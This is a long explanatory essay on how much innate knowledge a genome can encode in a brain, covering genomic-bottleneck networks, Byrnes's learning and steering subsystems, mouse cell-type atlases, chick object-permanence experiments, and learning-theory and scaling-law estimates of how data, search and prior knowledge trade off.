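In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an algorithm. A large network, the p-network (for phenotype), performs a task, and a much smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights. Each unit in the p-network has a unique binary label, which stands for the molecules on a neuron's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so with ten-digit labels it has 20 inputs and one output. Running it on every pair of units produces the whole p-network.

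A good g-network has to be small and also has to produce a large network that works without training. Shuvaev and colleagues express this as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the large network's error before any learning, H is the size of the g-network G, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they chose a size and then reduced the error as follows:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it on the task for several steps.
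2. Train the g-network to reproduce the weights that result.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the g-network's approximations.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle.

They then tested the large network with the generated weights and no further training. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Another was to sort colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on either task.

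| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A g-network with about 2,000 parameters can produce a network that recognizes digits almost as well as a fully trained one. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy before learning fell to chance, so the g-network had captured how the strong and weak connections were arranged, as well as their proportions.

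The compressed networks mostly gained a higher starting accuracy. On the photographs, they learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same accuracy. The g-network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and the large network it generated learned that task slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The results were better when Shuvaev and colleagues moved from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. Generating only the first one or two layers from the photograph g-networks helped more than copying those layers from a trained network, so compression had removed some details that were specific to the photographs. Generating the last two layers made learning worse than starting from random weights. The early layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges, which most pictures share.

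A human genome would have to compress the brain's list of synapses almost 600,000-fold, several hundred times the best ratio in the table. Step 2 has no counterpart in biology, because the connections a parent strengthens by learning do not change the DNA it passes on. The experiments show that some capable networks have short descriptions, but provide little evidence that natural selection could produce such descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues say that their two loops are not detailed models of learning and evolution.

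In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to networks with memory. In reservoir computing, engineers leave a network's internal connections fixed and train only the part that reads out the answer. Hamidi and colleagues built such a network from a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 units each. It received a stream of ones and zeros and had to judge, for example, whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. Once the network was more than 98% accurate, they added another copy of the module and increased n by one. Each copy kept the same internal wiring, so the network had to learn only the new connections between modules and to the readout.

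In one version, ordinary training set each connection between modules. In the other, a g-network with three layers of 16 units generated the connections from three numbers: the sending unit's position, the receiving unit's position, and the module's place in the chain. With ordinary training, the number of parameters grows with the length of the chain and the square of the module size, reaching roughly 240,000 connections between modules for modules of 80 units and sequences of up to 40 digits. The size of the g-network hardly changed as the task became harder.

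The generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better, especially when the modules were small. Their connections were very regular. Hamidi and colleagues could reconstruct 90% of the pattern across 30 modules from two to six components, but needed more than 25 for directly trained networks. However, some g-networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random initial weights.

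The tasks suit this method unusually well. Checking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones means repeating one operation at every step, so a short rule should describe the solution. It remains unknown whether similarly short rules could describe solutions for vision or language.

### Does a small genome mean a small prior?

Even a few megabytes from evolution could matter a lot, because a short instruction can greatly reduce what has to be learned, as the straight-line rule did in the number puzzle. Suppose an image of 28 by 28 pixels feeds into a layer of the same size. If every pixel connects to every unit, the network has 614,656 weights to learn. A convolutional network that reuses a single three-by-three detector across the image has nine. The instruction to reuse the detector takes a line or two of code and removes more than 99.99% of the weights. A hundred megabytes of such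 instructions could constrain a learner enormously, although how much data each bit saves depends on what it specifies.

But a short program cannot specify every possible structure. A genome of n bits has 2ⁿ possible versions, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different brains in the same surroundings. Even if each of 10¹⁴ synapses could only be strong or weak, they would have 2 to the power of 100 trillion possible settings. The human genome can select among at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion, a tiny fraction of them. If the weights of a trained language model follow no compact rule, no genome could pass on anything like them. A foal's ability to run soon after birth must therefore come from wiring that has a short description.

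This also weakens the analogy between evolution and pretraining. Yudkowsky told Alexander that evolution searched through compact wiring algorithms, whereas AI training adjusts the weights of a very large network directly. Pretraining can store millions of unrelated facts in those weights, but the genome has room for few of them. So what a pretrained model brings to a new task may be very different from what a baby is born with, even if both speed up later learning.

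A newborn receives more than DNA. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* describes genetic "encoding" as a metaphor, because even a gene for a protein gives the right result only under the right conditions. The fertilised egg supplies the machinery that reads the DNA, and no one has measured how much information that machinery contains. Much of it is common to all animals, however, so it probably explains little of how brains differ between species.

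The environment contributes information too. Some circuits in the visual cortex can organise themselves through use, so the genome does not have to describe them in full. Yudkowsky warns against attributing too much to the environment. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the instructions for making fur are inherited. The animal must also inherit a way to sense the cold and link it to fur growth, which takes more genetic information than growing thick fur all year round. An artificial system given a child's experience without the inherited machinery for responding to it might develop very differently.

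A short description can also be extremely hard to find. Even 7.5 megabytes is 60 million bits, and the number of possible files of that size has 18 million digits. We can know that the wiring instructions are short without knowing what they are. Yudkowsky said that neuroscientists still could not explain how the genome's wiring algorithms give rise to something like empathy.

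## What the genome appears to specify

A genome too small to list the brain's connections could still specify large-scale wiring, learning rules, reward and loss functions, some complete circuits, and a timetable for development. Every animal brain probably inherits some of each. Researchers disagree about which of these contains most of the evolved prior, and so about what engineers would have to copy.

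### How to tell what is innate

An ability that appears early in life is not necessarily innate. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, suggests asking three questions about any newborn behaviour.

- Is the behaviour real? Two respected books say that newborn babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. But babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating anyone.
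- Has the animal already learned it? A three-month-old baby has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may begin in the womb.
- Which part of the brain produces it? A behaviour controlled by the brainstem reveals little about what the cortex contains at birth.

The five candidates need different kinds of evidence. Large-scale wiring, meaning which brain areas connect to which, is probably innate if it follows the same pattern in every member of a species and appears before the senses could have shaped it. Byrnes cites a map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas, which connect to each other systematically. Finer wiring is less regular. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations, so the genome cannot be setting those connections one by one.

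To show that a learning rule is innate, researchers would look for it in brains too young to have acquired it from experience. One such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a connection according to how closely in time the sending and receiving neurons fire. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) states that this rule operates before birth in mammals and before hatching in birds. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that any adequate theory of the cortex must describe something close to a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. This standard for judging theories doesn't show which algorithm the cortex uses.

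A reward function is probably innate if an animal seeks or avoids something before it could have learned the consequences. Finding the circuit behind a drive is weaker evidence that the drive is innate. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when mice are reunited. Those mice had lived with other mice, so learning may have shaped what they missed.

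An innate circuit connects a particular cue to a particular response. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird would. The clearest test of whether a response is innate is to raise an animal without the cue and then present the cue for the first time. Researchers can also remove the parts of the brain that might have learned the behaviour and see whether it persists. Carter, Witt and colleagues reported in 1982 that infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally.

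A developmental timetable sets when each part of the brain grows, when it learns and when it stops changing. If the timetable is innate, it should stay much the same when researchers alter the animal's experience. The timetable may also include training data. Long before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas. Wood and colleagues point out that each wave is a single connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. In simulations they cite, networks that combined these waves with spike-timing-dependent plasticity developed useful priors for vision. A brain could therefore learn something about objects before it sees any, and the genome would need to specify only the waves and the learning rule.

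### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part has to learn before it is useful. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He says its first outputs are no more useful than random ones. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It produces reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

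The learning subsystem still inherits its learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how quickly each area learns, so it is not a blank slate. Byrnes says his definition would allow even 50,000 different learning algorithms in different parts of the cortex, though he doubts there are that many. A circuit can also change with experience without being part of the learning subsystem. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins fights, but the circuit may do little more than keep a tally.

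In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses the division to explain why mammals process vision twice. The visual cortex forms its own categories from experience, so the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will represent a diving bird. An innate escape response therefore needs an innate detector, which mammals have in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. Taste and smell also have two processing routes.

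The division could also explain how similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. In an example that Byrnes admits is oversimplified, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. On this view, flexible intelligence depends heavily on the size of the learning part. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Enlarging a structure that repeats the same circuit might take only a few genetic changes.

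Byrnes thinks of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes as something like the source code for a machine-learning project. On his view, they contain learning algorithms, network architectures and settings, and code for computing rewards, regulating the heartbeat and carrying out reflexes. He therefore compares evolution to a search over architectures and reward functions rather than to pretraining. If he is right, people could in principle write an equivalent by hand once they knew what it had to contain.

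Byrnes's evidence for the learning subsystem is indirect. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, yet adults use it for vision, language and planning, which is easier to explain if one general algorithm learns different things in different places. Some studies also suggest that babies' movements depend mainly on areas below the cortex. But his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts he can explain by assuming the division, and he is the main judge of those explanations. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the division, because they think the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks.

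### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, suspects that AI researchers have neglected reward functions. In Patel's December 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that machine learning favours mathematically simple losses, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may instead have produced many losses for different brain areas, with losses switching on at different stages of development to create a curriculum.

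The difficulty is that people care about many things that their genes could not describe. Marblestone would be ashamed to misstate a famous scientist's theory on a podcast, but no ancestral genome could refer to podcasts. He illustrates Byrnes's solution with spiders:

1. The superior colliculus detects something small, dark and high in contrast moving quickly towards the body.
2. An innate circuit makes the person flinch. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire during the flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
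3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the person's learned model of the world. It learns to predict the flinch from what was active up to a few seconds earlier, and the flinch itself supplies the correct answer.
4. Neurons that represent spiders were often active just before a flinch, so their connections to the predictor become stronger. Connections that do not help the prediction become weaker.
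5. The word "spider" activates the same neurons, because the person has learned what it means.
6. When someone says "there's a spider on your back", the word activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem reacts although nothing has moved.

A very simple predictor shows how steps 3 to 6 could work. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a prediction, p. It then corrects each weight:

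wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

Here y is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it does not, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose η is 0.5, the spider neurons are the only active input, and their weight starts at zero. Over three flinches, the weight rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, so the word alone produces a prediction of 0.875. Hearing it repeatedly without flinching would lower the weight.

Patel objected that nobody had trained the predictor on spoken warnings. Marblestone replied that the learned model of the world generalises, because its spider neurons respond whether a person sees a spider, hears the word or reads a book about spiders. The genome has to supply only the detector, the flinch and a predictor that can learn.

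Patel inferred that a reward function could take very little of the genome, since each reward might be one line of code. A thousand lines of 80 characters would take 80 kilobytes, about 1% of Yudkowsky's estimate. This figure is probably too low, because a line that refers to skittering objects also needs code to detect them. Patel raised this problem too, and Marblestone agreed that much of the genome's information about the brain may go into wiring the steering subsystem.

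Some animal studies fit parts of the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body and may train a different predictor in each. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to a song the bird has memorised from an older bird. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals stop. Rewards can therefore depend on learned memories and on the social situation. Neither finding shows that people learn to fear spiders by the steps above, and Asterisk says the details of the theory are far from validated.

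### What the cell atlases show

Marblestone's other evidence comes from the variety of neurons. If two neurons have to connect without any learning, they probably need molecules that let them recognise each other, so innate circuits should require many distinct cell types. A learning area can repeat a few types many times. The steering subsystem should therefore have more types than the learning areas.

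Two atlases of the mouse brain broadly confirm this. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) measured which genes were active in about 4 million cells and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 are neuronal.

| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, including the hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
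| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Some clusters belong to more than one group, so the rows add up to more than 5,205. The last two rows contain nearly half of all neuronal clusters. The cortex, defined broadly as in the first row, has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures but only an intermediate number of clusters.

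In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. They then counted the cell types needed to account for 95% of the mapped material in each small brain structure. The midbrain had the highest average, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla. The two teams used different methods, so an error in either one is unlikely to explain the result.

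Subcortical types are more specialised in that each usually occupies a smaller area, but they also resemble each other more closely than cortical types do. Yao and colleagues found that a single cortical area contains more clusters than many of the small nuclei in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. They warn that some clusters may not be true cell types, and that their method lost many large neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain, which could make the counts there too low.

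Evidence from humans is more limited. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* identifies 452 clusters, but this number depends on how finely the cells were clustered, so it is not comparable with the mouse figures. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites an atlas in which a particularly varied group of neurons is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least common in the telencephalon.

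These counts fit Byrnes's division, but they do not show that the extra cell types compute rewards. Many may control breathing, posture or digestion. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower part of the brain has many dedicated types because it handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction. The boundary is also less clear than the theory implies, since neurons in the striatum-like parts of the amygdala closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, although Byrnes assigns much of the amygdala to the learning subsystem. Most importantly, cell-type counts cannot show whether the cortex is useless before it learns.

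### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that babies begin life with core knowledge, a set of separate systems for understanding objects, number, space and agents. Core knowledge is more specific than a learning rule because it includes expectations about the world. One is object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist and moves along a continuous path while out of sight.

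Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, tested object permanence in chicks, which can walk and search soon after hatching. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. In the first experiment, eight chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first days in a chamber whose walls showed one virtual object moving around a room, always in full view. From the fifth day, the object moved behind one of two screens, and cameras recorded which screen the chick stayed near for the next two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks preferred the screen hiding the object.

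The chicks might have just gone to where the object disappeared. In a harder version, a screen moved to the centre, hid the object and carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight chicks still preferred the correct screen.

The second experiment gave chicks evidence against object permanence. Four grew up in a world where the object always came out from behind the screen it had entered. For another four, it always came out from behind the opposite screen. The two patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. When the object then stayed hidden, all eight spent more of the first minute near the screen it had entered.

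The groups were very small, although each chick in the first experiment completed more than 700 trials. The results are good evidence that chicks do not learn object permanence from watching things disappear and return. They are weaker evidence for Wood and colleagues' conclusion that object permanence develops before hatching, because the chicks had watched visible objects move smoothly for several days before the tests. In earlier work, chicks that saw objects make visible jumps developed impaired object permanence. Chicks may therefore instead inherit a strong tendency to extend smooth visible motion to hidden objects. The experiments did not test number, space or agents.

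They also do not rule out Byrnes's theory, which allows for learning before birth and for innate abilities outside the learning subsystem. If a chick's brain learns about objects from retinal waves, the expectation is learned, but the genome still reliably produces it. Wood and colleagues speculate that a critical period then fixes the expectation, which could explain why later evidence had so little effect.

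### What engineers would have to build

If the inheritance is mostly reward functions, engineers could keep general learning methods and work on the signals that train them. A human brain could have hundreds or thousands of these signals, but a machine might not need them all. Byrnes thinks general intelligence probably requires curiosity and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people and speech, but not hunger, disgust or a fear of spiders. With curiosity alone, a system might study the shapes of clouds forever. Even the necessary drives may matter only early in training, until the system has learned that seeking information is useful.

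Simple signals can support a lot of learning. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a mechanism that detects when one thing moves another and labels the likely mover as a hand. Using the assumption that people tend to look towards hands, the model can then learn to tell where a person is looking, which could help a child learn by imitation.

If architecture matters most, researchers would need to focus on how a network is set up before training. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) propose replacing random initial weights with developmental programs that grow a structured network from compact rules. They point out that the visual cortex has edge detectors, and the auditory cortex has maps of pitch, before any task-specific learning. They expect networks that start with this kind of structure to need less data, but this is a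 proposal rather than an experimental result. Engineers could also copy wiring from maps of the brain. They might not need to copy all of it, since some infants recover fully from brain damage.

If the inheritance is mostly content, engineers would have to supply expectations about objects, number, space and agents. They could code these by hand, or train a network on artificial patterns that resemble retinal waves before showing it real images. But a machine with an expectation of continuous motion as rigid as the chicks' would have trouble with a video game in which objects teleport.

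## How prior knowledge, data and computation replace one another

A learner without an evolved prior can try to make up for it with more data or more computation. Learning theory suggests that, roughly, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the missing information, while the time needed for blind search doubles with every missing bit.

### No free lunch, and why the world is an exception

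No learner can do well on every possible problem. For example, suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The last two labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all 256 ways of labelling the eight inputs are equally likely, the six known labels give no reason to prefer any of these endings, so any guess about a new input is right half the time. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right on average over all yes-or-no problems, a result described in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023).

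The common conclusion that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner follows from this only if real problems are like a random sample of all possible labellings. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they are not, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried to well below their original size, which would almost never be possible with random labels.

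A general preference for simple patterns can help with many unrelated problems. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures, then trained convolutional networks designed for images on them. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probability to continuations that kept a number sequence simple.

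However, simplicity alone can't replace an evolved prior. "Run from a dark shape that expands overhead" is no simpler than "approach it", and a young mouse can't safely test which is better. Evolution favoured the first rule because it helped the mouse's ancestors survive.

### What missing knowledge costs in data

The Occam bound puts a number on the value of a prior. A learner assigns each possible rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data. It then sees m independent examples and picks a rule that fits them all. The danger is that a bad rule may fit by luck, and the bound limits that danger in three steps:

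1. Take a rule whose true error rate is above ε. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all m is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Allow each rule a chance of P(h)δ of fitting by luck, where δ is the total risk the learner will accept. Setting e^(−εm) equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m.
3. The prior probabilities add up to no more than 1, so the chance that any rule breaks its limit is at most δ.

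With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples therefore satisfies:

error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves the first step for a single rule, and *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) uses the second and third to cover all rules at once. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) points out that the guarantee holds even if the prior is false, but is weak if the rules that fit well had low prior probability.

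Suppose one learner's prior is B bits worse than another's, meaning that it gives the right rule a probability 2ᴮ times smaller. This adds B × ln 2, or about 0.69B, to the top of the fraction. The learner with the worse prior therefore needs about 0.69B/ε more examples to get the same guaranteed error ε.

Ten megabytes, or 80 million bits, is a plausible size for the part of the genome that describes the brain. At an error rate of 1%, the extra examples come to 0.69 × 80,000,000 / 0.01, or about 5.5 billion. At one example per second, nonstop, this would take 176 years. A machine that took in a thousand per second would need 64 days, if someone could supply the examples.

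The 5.5 billion is an upper bound, and a real learner might need far fewer. The calculation assumes that the right rule depends on all 80 million bits, but recognising cars, for example, probably doesn't depend on the genome's instructions for suckling. Still, a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so working out 80 million unknown bits exactly takes at least 80 million such labels. A picture or a sentence can carry much more than one bit.

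Learning takes more examples if no available rule fits them perfectly. McAllester's version of the bound then limits the gap between a rule's error on the examples and its true error to the square root of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m). If the prior is 10 megabytes worse, keeping this gap within one percentage point takes about 280 billion extra examples, 50 times as many extra examples as when a rule fits perfectly.

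Langford also stresses that these guarantees assume the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases. An animal's experience constantly breaks this assumption, because each moment closely resembles the one before. The bound also doesn't cover how long it takes to find a rule that fits.

### What it costs in blind search

The simplest way to find a rule is to try every program. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proved in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that, for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, a version of this search is at most a constant factor slower than the best possible method, apart from a small amount of added time. Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) illustrates this with factoring a number. The computer spends half its time running the first program in a list of all programs, a quarter on the second, an eighth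 on the third, and so on until one outputs a factor.

The constant can be enormous. In the usual version, a program of L bits gets 2⁻ᴸ of the computer's time. If the right program takes one second to run, the search may take 2ᴸ seconds.

A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine that runs a million times faster can make up for only about 20 missing bits, or two and a half bytes. A billion-fold speed-up makes up for 30. The contrast with learning from data is extreme:

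| Missing information | Extra examples in the guarantee, at 1% error | Extra time for blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,400 | 10⁶-fold |
| 40 bits | 2,800 | 10¹²-fold |
| 1,000 bits | 69,000 | 10³⁰¹-fold |
| 80 million bits (10 megabytes) | 5.5 billion | a factor with 24 million digits |

By the same arithmetic, ten bits of correct information about the program shorten the search as much as a thousand-fold increase in speed. Past experience can supply such information. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) relates the maximum speed-up a general problem solver can get from past data to the information those data share with the new problem.

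### How gradient descent avoids blind search

Neural networks with billions of weights learn in weeks through gradient descent, a method that uses the score to guide each small change to the weights. A blind search could not train them that quickly.

Feedback on partial progress can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a lock has 20 switches. If the lock gives no sign until every switch is right, a burglar may have to try all 1,048,576 settings. If a display shows how many switches are right, the burglar can flip them one at a time, keep the changes that raise the count, and open the lock after about 20 tries. Gradient descent also uses feedback on partial progress, but it gets a direction for every weight at once. Computing those directions takes only about twice the arithmetic of running the network forward.

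A network can learn through small changes to its weights only if the score changes smoothly with the weights and partly correct solutions score better than useless ones. Each improvement must also be large enough to detect in the available examples, since a small sample gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights. Vision and language seem to meet these conditions well. A network that detects edges is already slightly better at recognising cats, and one that has learned common word pairs can predict some words before it has learned any grammar. The architecture and starting weights affect which partial solutions the network can find, so a good prior can make a search feasible when it would otherwise fail.

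Parity problems do not meet the conditions. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label records whether ten secret positions contain an odd number of ones. There are about 17 trillion sets of ten positions, so identifying the right one takes only about 44 bits of information. But a learner that has found some of the positions, even nine of the ten, still predicts no better than a coin toss, so the gradient gives almost no guidance.

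Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that a simplified form of gradient descent with limited numerical precision needs a number of fresh examples that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible secrets. The Occam bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one experiment, they trained a 75-million-parameter network on 100,000 examples of the ten-position problem. The network fitted all of them but got only 50.7% of new ones right. They calculate that a short program that fitted the same examples would almost certainly be more than 99% accurate on new ones.

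A learner that knows the rule is a parity avoids both problems. Each example then gives a linear equation about which positions matter. Slightly more than 100 equations are usually enough to find all ten positions, and solving them by school algebra takes a fraction of a second. This prior knowledge replaces an impractical amount of data or search, even though it reveals none of the secret positions.

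Singhal and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained language model could supply useful prior knowledge. They gave the model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule and had it propose up to five short programs. They ran these on another 100 examples and kept the most accurate. If each proposal is good with probability p, the search needs roughly 1/p proposals, however many programs of that length exist. With OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, the method scored 100% on ten of 13 tasks, including the parity problem and recognising 100-digit primes. On a task based on a cryptographic function, it did no better than chance.

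The count of five proposals probably understates how much the model searched. It could test many ideas by running code before submitting one, and without that ability it scored 100% on only one task. It had also learned from human writing, which includes standard tests for prime numbers. The experiment shows how much search a good prior can save, but people had done much of the work of producing this prior.

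### Learning a prior from many tasks

Learners can also acquire a prior from related tasks and spread the work of learning it across them. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gives the standard theory. In Baxter's example, each task is to recognise a different handwritten character. Correcting for small rotations and shifts helps with every character, so a learner that works out this correction on some characters should need fewer examples to learn the next.

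The Occam bound gives a simple version of the result. Suppose a learner faces n tasks and has m examples of each. It takes S bits to describe the bias that all the tasks share, and another T bits to describe the solution to each task. Together, the solutions take S + nT bits, and the learner has nm examples to find them with. Leaving out the small δ term, an average error of ε requires:

examples per task ≈ 0.69 × (T + S/n) / ε

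Let the shared bias take 10 megabytes and each solution another 1,000 bits, with an error rate of 1%.

| Number of tasks | Examples needed per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 620,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 75,000 |
| Bias already known | 69,000 |

A learner with only one task would have to learn the whole bias from that task's examples. When a million tasks share the bias, less than a tenth of each task's examples go toward learning it. Evolution had far more than a million lives to draw on, so an animal can start with a bias that it could never have learned by itself.

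This calculation covers only the tasks in the training set. Baxter also proves that a bias learned from enough tasks will probably suit new tasks from the same source. For a network trained on n tasks that uses W weights to turn its input into k features, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to k + W/n. A new task then needs a number of examples proportional to k, because only the final layer still has to learn. In one experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a similarity measure from 400 Japanese characters, then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

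The number of training tasks also has to be large, and the number that Baxter's guarantee requires grows in proportion to W. A learner with plenty of data about a single task may therefore end up with a bias that suits only that task. An animal's ancestors met a great variety of situations, but a model trained on a billion similar images may not acquire an equally general bias.

Learning a bias also takes some prior knowledge. The designer has to choose the set of possible biases, which Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. If no bias in the set suits the tasks, no amount of experience helps. Choosing this set is often easier than choosing the bias itself. For example, a designer might assume only that a small number of useful features exist, and let a network find them.

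Baxter's theory covers the number of examples needed but not the computing time, so the best bias could still be very hard to find. Meta-learning systems can search for it by gradient descent, but they may settle on a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists.

### Can a bigger model make up for less data?

Another way to use computation is to make a model larger. The best-known estimate of how much this helps is the Chinchilla scaling law, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022. The law estimates a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, D.

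loss = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. The penalties are added together, so a larger model reduces the second term without affecting the third.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel uses this to calculate how much data an unlimited number of parameters could save:

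1. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when 0.34 times the parameter penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty. The parameter penalty is then 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data penalty.
2. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter penalty disappears.
3. The data penalty can then rise to 1.82 times its old value without changing the total loss.
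4. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this saving to tenfold. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly fifty thousand to a million times as many, so a tenfold saving hardly reduces the gap. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

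The calculation shows that size alone is not enough, but it does not establish a limit on what computation can do. The law describes networks with one kind of architecture, trained in one way on one kind of text, mostly without repetition. Changing any of these conditions could change its constants. The law also comes from models that had plenty of data for their size, so applying it to an infinitely large model with little data is a long extrapolation.

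Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that situation more directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They gave language models only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel's estimate for a person, and set no limit on computation. With the usual approach, the models began to memorise the text when it was repeated too often, and they got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts that a larger model always does better.

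Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and discourages complicated solutions. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. The second was training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the lowest loss that each approach could reach with unlimited computation.

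| Approach | Lowest loss | Data saved compared with the usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach, best settings | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger network | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Ever more and ever larger networks, averaged | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best system that Kim and colleagues trained, an average of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They found similar reductions with up to 1.6 billion tokens. With strong weight decay, the parameter penalty shrank in proportion to about 1/N instead of 1/N^0.34, so at least one of the law's constants depends heavily on the training method.

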